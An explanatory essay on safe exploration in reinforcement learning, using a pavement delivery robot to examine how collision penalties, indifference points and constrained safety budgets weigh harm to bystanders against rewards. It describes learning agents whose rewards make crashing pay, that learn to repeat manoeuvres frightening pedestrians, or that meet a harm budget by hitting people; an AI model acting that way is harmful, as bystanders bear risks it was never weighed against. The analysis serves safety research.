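# Whose harm counts when a learning agent explores among bystanders

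## Exploration and the people it can harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent faces a situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The action changes the situation, and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses using a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. The agent is not told which action was right. It has only the rewards to learn from, and the important ones often come long after the actions that led to them.

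*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes some of the smallest worlds in which this can happen. Each is a grid of at most ten squares by ten, where an agent can move left, right, up or down. In several of them, the agent loses one point for every step and gains fifty for reaching a goal square. Reaching the goal ends the episode (one complete run) and returns the world to its starting arrangement. An agent can learn a short route from these rewards, but only if it has at some point wandered onto one. An agent that always repeated its best move so far might settle on the first route that worked and never find a shorter one.

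A learning agent explores when it takes actions partly to learn what they do, while their results are still uncertain. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, hold that every autonomous learning agent must sometimes explore. In one common method, the agent picks a random action some fraction of the time. In another, it assumes untried actions will turn out well until experience shows otherwise. They point out that neither method includes any attempt to avoid danger. An agent may also explore a great deal. When Leike and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow for a million moves, they usually began with every move random and lowered the share evenly to one in a hundred over the first 900,000. Nearly half of the million moves were therefore random, which used only a little electricity because the grid was simulated.

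### A delivery robot in a crowd

A small wheeled robot carries parcels along city pavements for a delivery firm, which rewards it for each parcel delivered and deducts a little for every second on the way. Its current policy is to queue behind slow walkers. There may be faster routes: along the shopfronts, along the kerb, or straight at the gap between two people, who might move aside. The robot cannot judge these routes until it has some experience of them. If it tries the gap, it may hit a bollard and break a wheel, or get boxed in and deliver the parcel late, and it may also knock someone down.

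Some of this trial and error can happen in a simulator, and roboticists commonly train that way. But Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly reproduce many complex situations. Strangers' reactions to an approaching robot seem a likely example. They also suspect that exploration could do more harm when it follows one coherent plan for a long time than when it consists of isolated random moves. A robot that spends a week testing the shopfront side of the pavement will meet many more people coming out of doors than one that swerves there once at random.

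Exploration can affect four parties: the agent, its owner, participants and bystanders. The agent is the robot itself, and damage to it is in practice a repair bill for the owner, the firm that runs the agent and gains from what it learns. A participant knowingly takes part, like an engineer who walks beside the robot during trials or a volunteer who agrees to stand in its way. A bystander is exposed to the robot's actions but does not run or use the robot and has not agreed to take part. "Third party" is a slightly wider term that also includes bystanders' property and outside organisations.

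Robotics researchers have recognised bystanders as a distinct role since at least 2002, when Scholtz's *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* distinguished them from supervisors, operators, mechanics and teammates. Scholtz's bystander does not explicitly interact with the robot but shares its space, and so needs some idea of how it behaves. She expected supervisors, operators and mechanics to have a display showing what the robot was doing, but bystanders would certainly not have one. More recent work uses the term "incidentally copresent persons", which *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) defines as people with no prior intention of engaging with the robot. According to *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), such people are often the relevant ones around a public robot, but research still concentrates on active users.

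Bystanders make the learning problem worse by getting out of the way. The field study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) followed delivery robots through crowded streets and recorded near-collisions, hesitation and people sidestepping at the last moment. Pedestrians kept giving way to the robots. Suppose an exploring robot tries a gap in the crowd and a man jumps aside. His jump lets the parcel arrive early, which raises the reward. Because the reward doesn't account for his fright, training makes the robot more likely to repeat the manoeuvre.

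Delivery robots have already been linked to injuries, though the known cases do not show that the robots were exploring. In October 2026 a robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light and a bus driver braked hard. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the incident to a misread signal, which is an error of perception, and cited night-time lighting and an illuminated advertisement, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. In KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant alleges that a Starship robot knocked her to the ground in 2023, but the allegation does not establish why the robot moved as it did. Bystanders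 can also suffer smaller harms, as when a cluster of robots blocked a Chicago pavement after what their operator described as a deployment error, reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

The Tallinn crash still shows that a robot can be involved in injuring people it never touches. The injured were inside a bus, and a penalty triggered by the robot's bumper would have recorded one impact with the bus and none of the falls. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, but this could protect only people who came along later.

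### Who gains from the learning

Exploration has the same pattern by design. The robot uses what it learns from the gap in later deliveries, which benefits its owner and future customers. Later pedestrians may benefit too, if it learns to keep clear, but the person on the ground has already been hurt. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on people other than those who decide on the activity, an externality.

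Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, apply the term "externality" to exploration. They study the contextual bandit, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which a user arrives, the system picks one option (such as a news article), observes a response (such as a click), and moves on to the next user. They reason that the system would pass over the option that looks best now only for the sake of future users. Exploration is therefore a burden that future users impose on the present one.

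They also show that the harm can fall unevenly between groups. In an example motivated by driving directions, a standard algorithm that serves only a minority falls short of the best possible service by a fixed total amount, however many people it serves. When the algorithm also serves the majority, the minority's shortfall grows with the square root of the number of users. In a slight variation, the majority's presence helps the minority instead, and no algorithm can secure the better of the two outcomes every time. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) calls the harmful case "somewhat pathological" because it depends on a fixed time horizon chosen for that instance. With an unlimited horizon, no group ends up worse off for another's presence. This is a reasonable answer for groups that keep using a service indefinitely, but it offers little to someone who has already been injured,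 such as a person with a broken wrist.

Raghavan and colleagues also report a more hopeful result in the same work. If the users are varied enough, an algorithm that always takes the option that currently looks best does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority essentially vanishes. Pavement crowds are varied, so perhaps a robot could learn a good deal from ordinary deliveries without experimenting on anybody. But the proof concerns single choices whose outcome the system can see. A robot's move changes what happens next, and its sensors may never detect a bystander's injury.

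The people in these models are also all users, and the usual harm is being shown a dull article. Bird, Barocas and colleagues had already warned in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that autonomous experimentation raises more urgent questions where large populations depend on the system, as in transport and healthcare. An agent that explores on a pavement can also harm people who don't use the system.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue in *Ethical risk for AI* that any risk involves someone who decides on it, someone who benefits and someone who is exposed. A negative externality arises when one party decides and benefits while another is exposed. This creates a moral hazard, because people take risks more readily when others would suffer the consequences. In their robotaxi example, the passengers chose the ride, and the developer is accountable to them. Other road users can keep the cars off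 their streets only by campaigning to make them illegal, and Douglas and colleagues regard that relationship as one of domination.

How far the label fits is open to dispute, since Douglas and colleagues accept that laws and enforceable duties can limit the developer's power. But the imbalance is clear in the case of the delivery robot. Its owner has a ready reason to train it not to break its own wheels, while any comparable reason to avoid injuring strangers' ankles has to come from elsewhere, such as the law, the firm's reputation or the conscience of the people who run it.

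### How early safety research divided the problem

Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by what had gone wrong in the design, which leaves open who gets hurt. In "negative side effects", the designer writes down the wrong objective because the reward covers the task but leaves out the rest of the environment. In "safe exploration", the objective may be correct, but the agent acts before it knows enough. The examples in the two papers suggest whom researchers had in mind at the time.

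| Example | Source | Problem it illustrates | Whose loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet mop in an electrical outlet | Amodei and colleagues | Safe exploration | Unstated; plausibly the robot and the office |
| Helicopter hits the ground or damages property | Amodei and colleagues | Safe exploration | The robot's owner, or an unnamed property owner |
| Robot knocks over a vase | Amodei and colleagues | Side effects | Whoever owns the vase |
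| Robot that is not waterproof enters water | Leike and colleagues | Safe exploration | The robot, and so its owner |
| Agent pushes a box into a corner | Leike and colleagues | Side effects | Nobody in particular |
| Agent might collide with warehouse workers | Leike and colleagues | Switching an agent off | The workers, who do not appear in the grid |

The safe-exploration examples are mostly about machines and objects. Amodei and colleagues mention power grids and search-and-rescue operations, where a failure would endanger the public, but they use them to argue that designers cannot anticipate every catastrophe. In the island world of Leike and colleagues, the robot is given its distance from the water and must keep that distance above zero even while it is learning. A robot that falls in breaks, and the episode ends before it can reach the goal, so caution serves both the robot's reward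 and its owner's interest in keeping it intact.

The box world comes closer to harm done to others. The visible reward does not depend on what happens to the box, but a second score, hidden from the agent, deducts five points for leaving it beside a continuous wall and ten for leaving it in a corner. Leike and colleagues list "bumping into humans" alongside broken vases and scratched furniture in their discussion, but the test contains only the box. Under this scoring, a box left in a corner counts as much as ten steps of delay. An agent that stood still for the full hundred steps would do no damage but lose a hundred points, so it would rank far below one that jammed the box in a corner on its way to the goal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless idle agent can score worse than an unsafe one that finishes the job.

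Neither of the two agents the researchers trained solved the suite satisfactorily. The researchers expected this on the problems with a hidden score, since the agents had no mechanism for dealing with one. The agents were small programs from 2017, so the result is little evidence of what a current system can learn. The way the researchers divided the subject is of more interest now than the result.

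Amodei and colleagues do consider other people in their 2016 agenda, but in the discussion of side effects. There they call avoiding side effects a proxy for what really matters, which is avoiding negative externalities, and add that a side effect everyone likes needs no avoiding. Under safe exploration, the aim is to prevent consequences that "outweigh the long-term value of exploration", but they do not specify whose losses count or for whom the exploration has value.

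The delivery robot has both problems. Knocking someone down is a side effect, because the reward counts only parcels and seconds. It is also an exploration accident, because the robot had not yet learned that the person would fail to move. If the firm repairs only the reward, by adding a penalty for hitting people, the robot must still learn which manoeuvres hit people, and it may do so by hitting someone. If the firm repairs only the exploration, the robot will become careful only about what affects its reward, namely its schedule and any damage that would stop it delivering.

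Two families of methods partly close this gap. A constrained Markov decision process keeps a separate count of unsafe events within a set limit, and side-effect methods discourage changes that the agent cannot undo. With either, someone still has to decide whose harm to count and how much weight to give it.

Taking the kerb puts the robot's own wheels at risk, passing the shopfronts puts people leaving the shops at risk, and queuing delays the customer. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, but this isn't enough to choose between the options, because the harms fall on different people. Any policy that picks one route over another in effect places those harms on a common scale. A party's harm weight is how much its harm counts against another's on that scale. A designer who leaves bystanders out of the reward gives them a weight of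 zero, intentionally or not.

When an exploring agent can harm different parties, who sets the weight given to each party's harm, and when? An engineer may set it by choosing a penalty, or a manager by choosing a collision budget that counts a bruised pedestrian the same as a scraped bollard. A city may set it when it decides which streets a robot can use, and a court may revise it after someone is hurt.

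## Collision penalties and the risk they accept

The delivery firm can encourage its robot to avoid people by subtracting points whenever it hits something. In the simplest version, the reward is a fixed negative number if there is a collision and zero otherwise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen driving papers that use this version. An engineer picks the number by hand, and its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Losing 90 points is severe for a robot that earns 10 per parcel but minor for one that earns 1,000.

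The penalty therefore sets an exchange rate between deliveries and collisions. Because both count toward the same sum, some number of deliveries offsets one collision, even if nobody at the firm has calculated that number.

### Working out the exchange rate

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give a way to calculate it. They compare three runs: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there, and one in which the vehicle never leaves its parking place. Adding up the rewards over a run gives its total, G. Any sensible reward should rank success above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. Now suppose that setting out leads to success with probability p and to a crash with probability 1 − p. At one value of p, setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

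G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This value is the indifference point. If the agent's chance of success is any higher, driving earns more on average than staying put.

Say the robot's total is +10 for a successful delivery, 0 for staying at the depot and −90 for a run that ends in a collision. Then 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9, or nine deliveries for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance, counting half a route for the run that crashed:

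km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 1 km route, a firm that sets the collision penalty at nine times the reward would be accepting a robot that hits something every 9.5 km, even though such a penalty may sound strict.

When staying parked scores zero, the accepted distance between crashes, measured in route lengths, is roughly the crash penalty divided by the reward for success. To demand 2,000 km between crashes on this route, the firm would need a penalty of about 20,000 points. Penalizing time shortens the accepted distance. If the robot lost 10 points for a day at the depot, p would fall to 0.8 and the accepted distance to 4.5 km. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a vehicle stuck behind an obstacle, where the penalty for waiting can build up until it exceeds the penalty for ramming the obstacle. The calculation is the same if the obstacle is a person standing in a doorway.

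### The rates that driving researchers chose

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. In one of the ten, a collision appeared to be impossible. Of the other nine reward functions, seven gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked. For those seven there is no indifference point to calculate, since even a certain crash beats not setting out. (One of them belonged to a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards.)

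The two that passed still allowed frequent crashes. The one for turning at intersections allowed a crash every 0.11 km, and the one from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, allowed one every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. By that estimate, a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes as LeTS-Drive's reward required, and none of the nine required a longer distance than the teenager's.

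The comparison is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. Police reports miss many small bumps that a simulator would record, and Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the route lengths and speeds. They also left out discounting (counting later rewards for less), which nearly all the papers used in training.

CIRL, a driving system from 2018, received points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it could earn those points back in a sixth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that it lost 1,000 points for one second in the oncoming lane, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

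These rates seem to have come from tuning rather than from a judgement about pedestrians. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They set some weights, watched the agent learn, and adjusted them until it drove acceptably. The engineers therefore decided how much a stranger's injury should count while they were trying to get a car to learn.

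### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

The papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail date from 2017 to 2020, but some recent designs fail the same test, at least one of them deliberately. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give a simulated car up to 100 points for progress along its route. A collision ends the run and deducts one point, so crashing halfway earns 49 points, while staying parked earns none. They kept the deduction small so that training would not punish the car for starting to drive.

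Their car nevertheless drove more safely than earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning. On a benchmark in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, its rate of pedestrian collisions was 0.01, against 0.45 for an older system called Roach. The car could earn the full 100 points only by finishing without a crash, and with enough practice it usually avoided pedestrians. An agent trained on a reward that fails Knox and colleagues' test can therefore still learn to drive safely. The test measures how badly an agent can drive and still earn more reward by driving than by staying off the road, which matters most while the agent still drives badly.

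Under the same design, most of the loss the car learns from in a crash is the progress it would have made afterwards. If it hits a pedestrian in the first few metres, it loses about 100 points. If it hits one with one per cent of the route left, it loses only two, even though the injury may be identical.

Jaeger and colleagues met a version of this problem in a second simulator, nuPlan, where each run lasts 15 seconds and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose. Their cars drove aggressively to make quick progress, so the team added a bonus for surviving each moment, worth up to 60 of the 100 points. With the bonus, staying still for the whole run correctly scores higher (60) than crashing halfway through (49.6).

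Three other designs from 2025 are simple enough to test in the same way. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a car 100 points for crossing an intersection and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and can keep driving afterward. The figures below leave out smaller step-by-step rewards, such as those for smooth steering, which would change the results somewhat.

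| Reward | Arrives safely | Stays parked | Crashes | Route lengths per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 100 | 0 | 49 | None: crashing beats parking |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 100 | 60 | 49.6 | 0.8 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | 0 | −50 | 1.0 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle | 25 | 0 | −10 | 0.9 |
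| The same, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | 0 | −15 | 1.1 |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | 0 | 0.25, if it then arrives | None: crashing beats parking |

LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest that Knox and colleagues found, required about 26 route lengths of driving to offset each crash. None of these is stricter. The reward may not be a car's only restraint, since designers can also set a separate limit on collisions, but it still penalizes crashes very lightly relative to the distance driven.

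*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) does a little better. It scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds, and any collision replaces the whole chunk's reward with −5, so the car gets no credit for the progress it made just before impact. It applies the same −5 to a car that strays more than half a metre off the drivable area.

Other recent work varies the collision penalty during training. In self-play, many copies of a driving program learn by driving among one another. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each car's penalty at random between zero and a maximum, to fill the simulated roads with different kinds of driver. They also scale it with speed, so that a crash at 36 km/h is penalised twice as heavily as one at a crawl. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises the reward weights, then fixes them when the trained program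 is used. Whoever configures such a program could change how much a collision counts without retraining it, which moves the decision away from the engineer who trained it.

### What a single collision term hides

Abouelazm and colleagues criticize flat penalties for treating a gentle bump the same as a high-speed impact with a pedestrian. LeTS-Drive's penalty grew with the square of the speed but was the same for a pedestrian as for a static obstacle. *MindDrive* (2025) still counts collisions with pedestrians and vehicles as one kind of event.

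If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, a dented bumper counts twice. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues propose splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to outside objects, and the owner's repair costs, then dropping the last part if the reward already includes repairs elsewhere. For the delivery robot, this separates a pedestrian's injured ankle from a broken shop window, and both from a broken wheel. If one number covers all three, an engineer who lowers it because the repair bills turned out to be small also lowers the penalty for injuring a pedestrian.

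The CARLA leaderboard, a public contest for simulated driving, does make such a split. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by 0.50 for each pedestrian hit, 0.60 for each vehicle and 0.65 for each static object. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, sets coefficients of 1.0, 0.70 and 0.60 for the same three kinds of collision and divides the score by one plus the sum of the coefficients for all infractions.

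| What happens on the route | Score out of 100, version 2.0 | Score out of 100, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no infractions | 100 | 100 |
| Completed, one static object hit | 65 | 62.5 |
| Completed, one vehicle hit | 60 | 58.8 |
| Completed, one pedestrian hit | 50 | 50 |
| Completed, two static objects hit | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Completed, two pedestrians hit | 25 | 33.3 |
| Car never sets off | 0 | 0 |

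The penalties rank single collisions sensibly, but they are close in size. Hitting two objects loses more points than hitting one pedestrian under either version, and under the current one, so does running a red light and hitting a vehicle. Each further pedestrian also adds a smaller penalty than the one before, with 50 points lost for the first, about 17 for the second and about 8 for the third. A car that hits somebody and drives on to its destination scores higher than one that never sets off. These are contest scores, not training rewards, but developers who want to win have reason to train towards them, and Jaeger and colleagues modelled their reward closely on the earlier version.

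Separating harm to people from other harms does not settle how much harm to bystanders counts. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a separate penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but sets it at 15 points, the same penalty as for driving off the road. Knox and colleagues' category of harm to people also groups passengers with pedestrians, although passengers chose the ride. A different kind of planner divides risk between those two groups.

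Some designs also make the penalty depend on fault. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, penalise only the vehicle that was behind in a collision, or both if neither was clearly behind. They found that this rule mattered for stable training, and it makes sense not to penalise a truck when a car runs into the back of it. But a vehicle trained this way gets no collision penalty for a crash that someone else causes, even one it could have avoided, though the people in the other vehicle are hurt just as badly.

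Knox and colleagues tentatively suggest a more ambitious reward, the expected change in profit, measured in money, across everyone affected. This would avoid arbitrary points because government agencies already price small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. If a successful trip were worth $10, about 1.16 million trips would balance one death. That is far stricter than any reward in the table above. But the reward is still a single sum, so the firm's profits can cancel out a stranger's death even if the firm pays the stranger's family nothing.

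None of these penalties covers the man who jumped aside to let the robot through, but a penalty for near misses could. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a penalty that applies before any contact and depends on how close the car is to obstacles and surrounding vehicles and on how they are moving. Knox and colleagues would be wary of it, because they class a reward for keeping one's distance as "shaping", a hint about how to drive well, and warn that an agent can pursue hints at the expense of the real goal. The distinction between hint and goal is less clear for a person on foot, because being forced to leap out of the way is itself a harm.

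### When the agent refuses to move

Researchers have a practical reason for keeping penalties mild. An agent that has not yet learned to drive will crash often, and if each crash is heavily penalized, it may learn only to avoid driving. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) reports this in a simulated parking task. When the collision penalty outweighed the reward for parking, the car learned early on that entering the narrow space between parked vehicles usually led to a crash, so it stayed on the roadway or drifted away from the space.

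*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained several older methods for comparison, including one that gave −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. The resulting car travelled about 14 metres per run. It crashed in only 8 per cent of runs, but because it covered so little ground, this came to roughly 131 collisions per kilometre. The car had no reward for getting anywhere, so any penalty, even a mild one like this, would have made standing still the best choice. The result is therefore better evidence for rewarding progress than for lowering collision penalties.

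By the logic of the indifference point, an agent should stay parked when its chance of success is too low. Knox and colleagues accept this and agree that it can leave the agent stuck, since it never gets the practice that would make it safe. They propose either giving it a better starting policy or gradually raising the weight on collisions. For the second approach, the designer fixes a true penalty strict enough for real roads, starts training with a small fraction of it, and increases the weight to the full value as the agent improves. Knox and colleagues add that a mild penalty cannot be right throughout training, because a weight that deters a clumsy driver will be too weak for a skilled one.

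Qiu and colleagues already do something like this by raising the collision penalty as training goes on. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, adding the collision penalty only in a second stage, after the agent has explored freely in the first. Schedules can also have the opposite effect. In *CORAL* (2026), the bonus for reaching the goal grows with each stage of training, so a crash counts for relatively less as the car gets better, unless the crash penalty grows at least as fast.

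In a simulator, a rising penalty harms nobody and seems a good answer to the objection. In public, it would weight collisions least when the agent causes the most of them. Suppose the delivery firm trained its robot on the pavement and raised the penalty from 90 points to 20,000 over a year. The first pedestrians would meet a clumsy robot whose reward accepted a collision every 9.5 km, while people on the same street a year later would meet a practised one whose reward accepted one every 2,000 km.

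Starting with the full penalty would only partly protect the first pedestrians. The robot might still have to hit someone to learn which manoeuvres to avoid, though it would give them up sooner. It would be better to finish raising the penalty in a simulator, or among people who have agreed to take part, so that the full penalty applies from the first public delivery. The robot will probably still do some learning on the street, and Jaeger and colleagues say that researchers must still show that skills learned in a simulator carry over before reinforcement learning becomes relevant to real cars.

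A robot trained under the full penalty might sometimes stay where it is instead of setting off. If it stays at the depot, a parcel arrives late but the people outside are not harmed. But stopping partway along a route can put other people at risk, as when a robot stops on a crossing or a car stops in a traffic lane.

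## Safety budgets that add up harm to different parties

The delivery firm could instead limit its robot to, say, five collisions per 1,000 trips and train it to deliver as many parcels as possible within that limit, which is called a safety budget. With a fixed penalty, enough extra deliveries would offset any collision, but they can't make up for exceeding the budget.

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has the situations, actions and reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus one or more costs that record unsafe events separately. For a policy π, J_r(π) is the average total reward over an episode, and J_ci(π) is the average total of cost i. The problem is to

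maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every cost i

where d_i is the budget for cost i. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed this as the standard framework for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A person still has to pick each d_i and decide what each cost counts.

### How a budget becomes a price

The most common methods, according to Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the budget back into a penalty and let training set its size. The penalty per unit of cost is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda), and it works like a price. With a single cost, the agent tries to maximise

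J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d), where λ is never below zero.

Training alternates between two steps. The agent practises for a while, losing λ points for each unit of cost. Then the training program compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, adjust it like this:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d) / d

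Here η (eta) controls how fast the price moves, and the program keeps λ between zero and a chosen ceiling. (Their agent pays this price on a forecast of danger, not on the cost itself, but the adjustment works the same way.)

Suppose the robot's budget is five collisions per 1,000 trips, η is 10 and the penalty starts at zero. In the first 1,000 trips the robot has 20 collisions. The excess of 15 is three times the budget, so the penalty rises to 30 points. In the next 1,000 trips it has 10 collisions, and the penalty rises to 40. In the 1,000 after that it has four, a fifth below budget, and the penalty falls to 38. If the robot stays under budget for long enough, the penalty falls to zero.

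The firm therefore chooses how many collisions to accept, and training finds the penalty that produces roughly that number. If the firm doubled the reward for each parcel, a fixed penalty would be half as large relative to the reward. With a collision budget, training would raise the penalty until collisions fell back within the budget.

At the best solution, either the robot uses up its harm budget or the penalty weight on that harm is zero. A robot that averages three collisions against a budget of five therefore has no remaining incentive to avoid a fourth. The underlying property is called complementary slackness, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) relies on it in a proof. Ray and colleagues see the lack of further incentive as a strength of constraints, since a safety requirement generally has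 a saturation point beyond which reducing the measured harm further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. That is plausible for scuffed wheels but much harder to accept for pedestrians, because the fourth one is hurt just as badly whether the budget was three or five.

The penalty can also overshoot. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, compared 16 algorithms and found that measured harm swung around the limit more under Lagrangian methods than under methods that correct each new policy directly. One Lagrangian method spent more of its training both far above the limit and far below it. Simsir and colleagues prove that the swings even out. If the penalty never reaches its ceiling, the average measured harm after N adjustments exceeds the budget by at most d × (ceiling − starting penalty) / (η × N). With a ceiling of 100 points, the robot in the example would average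 at most half a collision over budget after 100 adjustments. They add that this guarantees nothing about any single policy or episode. A week with few collisions can offset a week with many in the average without helping the pedestrians who met the robot in the worse week.

### One budget or several

With several costs, each has its own weight, and the agent's reward at each step is the ordinary reward minus λ_1 times the first cost, λ_2 times the second, and so on. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must avoid collisions and also keep its battery charged. Each cost has a separate threshold, and a policy must satisfy them all. A designer could also sort costs by who or what is harmed, with one budget for the robot, one for shop windows and one for pedestrians. The same mathematics applies, so merging the parties into one budget is the designer's choice.

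The choice can change which behaviour counts as safe. Suppose the delivery robot can get past a crowd in two ways. In 1,000 trials, manoeuvre A causes 20 falls that damage only the robot. Manoeuvre B causes five such falls and strikes five pedestrians.

If every event counts as 1, A scores 20 and B scores 10, so B looks twice as safe. If a pedestrian strike counts w times as much as a fall, B scores 5 + 5w, which is more than A's 20 when w exceeds 3. A separate budget of one pedestrian strike per 1,000 trials rules out B whatever the weight.

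| Rule, per 1,000 trials | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event counts 1 | 20 | 10 | B preferred |
| A strike counts 3 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| A strike counts 10 | 20 | 55 | A preferred |
| Merged budget of 15 events | 20, over | 10, within | Only B allowed |
| Separate budget of 1 strike | 0 strikes, within | 5 strikes, over | Only A allowed |

Under the merged budget of 15, a robot that had been using A would have to switch to B, meeting its safety limit by hitting people instead of falling over. Raising the penalty would not help. At 30 points per event, A loses 600 points and B loses 300. At 300 points per event, the gap is ten times as wide and still favours B. A single penalty, however large, gives every party the same harm weight. With separate budgets, the penalties can differ, and their ratio is the harm weight that training produces.

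The separate budget has a loophole, because it limits an average. The robot could use B on one trial in five and A on the rest, averaging exactly one strike and 17 falls per 1,000 trials. If B is faster, this mixture earns more than A alone. Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise CMDPs for allowing solutions like this, which combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent overcautious behaviour. A budget of zero strikes would close the loophole, but a robot that is still learning may have to stay at the depot to meet it.

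Budgets can also conflict. If the firm allowed only 10 falls and one strike, A would break the first limit and B the second, and no mixture of the two would satisfy both. The robot would have to find a third manoeuvre or keep out of crowds. Until it did, the penalty weights on both limits would keep rising, and its behaviour would depend on which rose faster and where they were capped. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) observed in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that Lagrangian methods tend to ignore constraints that are hard to satisfy. The firm would do better to decide in advance which budget to loosen, and it could loosen its own repair budget without putting anyone else at risk.

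### The single count in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues published their proposal together with Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing it. A robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. It can incur a cost by entering a hazard (a circle marked on the floor), touching a vase or pillar, pressing the wrong button or hitting a "gremlin", a moving object. The gremlin most resembles a pedestrian, but none of these objects represents a person.

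At every step, the software reports a separate cost for each kind of element and a combined cost, so a researcher could give gremlins their own budget. In their experiments, however, Ray and colleagues used only the combined cost, which is 1 for any unsafe interaction "regardless of source", with a budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. In the button tasks, rolling into a marked circle, hitting a gremlin and pressing the wrong button each give a cost of 1, and doing all three in the same step still gives a cost of 1. Hitting some objects adds no cost, such as the one vase in the easier version of the goal task.

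The table shows results averaged over 18 tasks, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs. Return is the total reward per episode at the end of training, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. TRPO is another standard algorithm. CPO (constrained policy optimization) is designed to keep every update within the budget.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate |
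|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian version of PPO removed about three quarters of the unsafe steps and lost about three quarters of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the budget on nearly every task. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the budget, but its return was zero to the precision reported. Because the cost merges different kinds of harm, the fall in the cost rate could mean fewer hits on gremlins, fewer visits to painted circles, or both.

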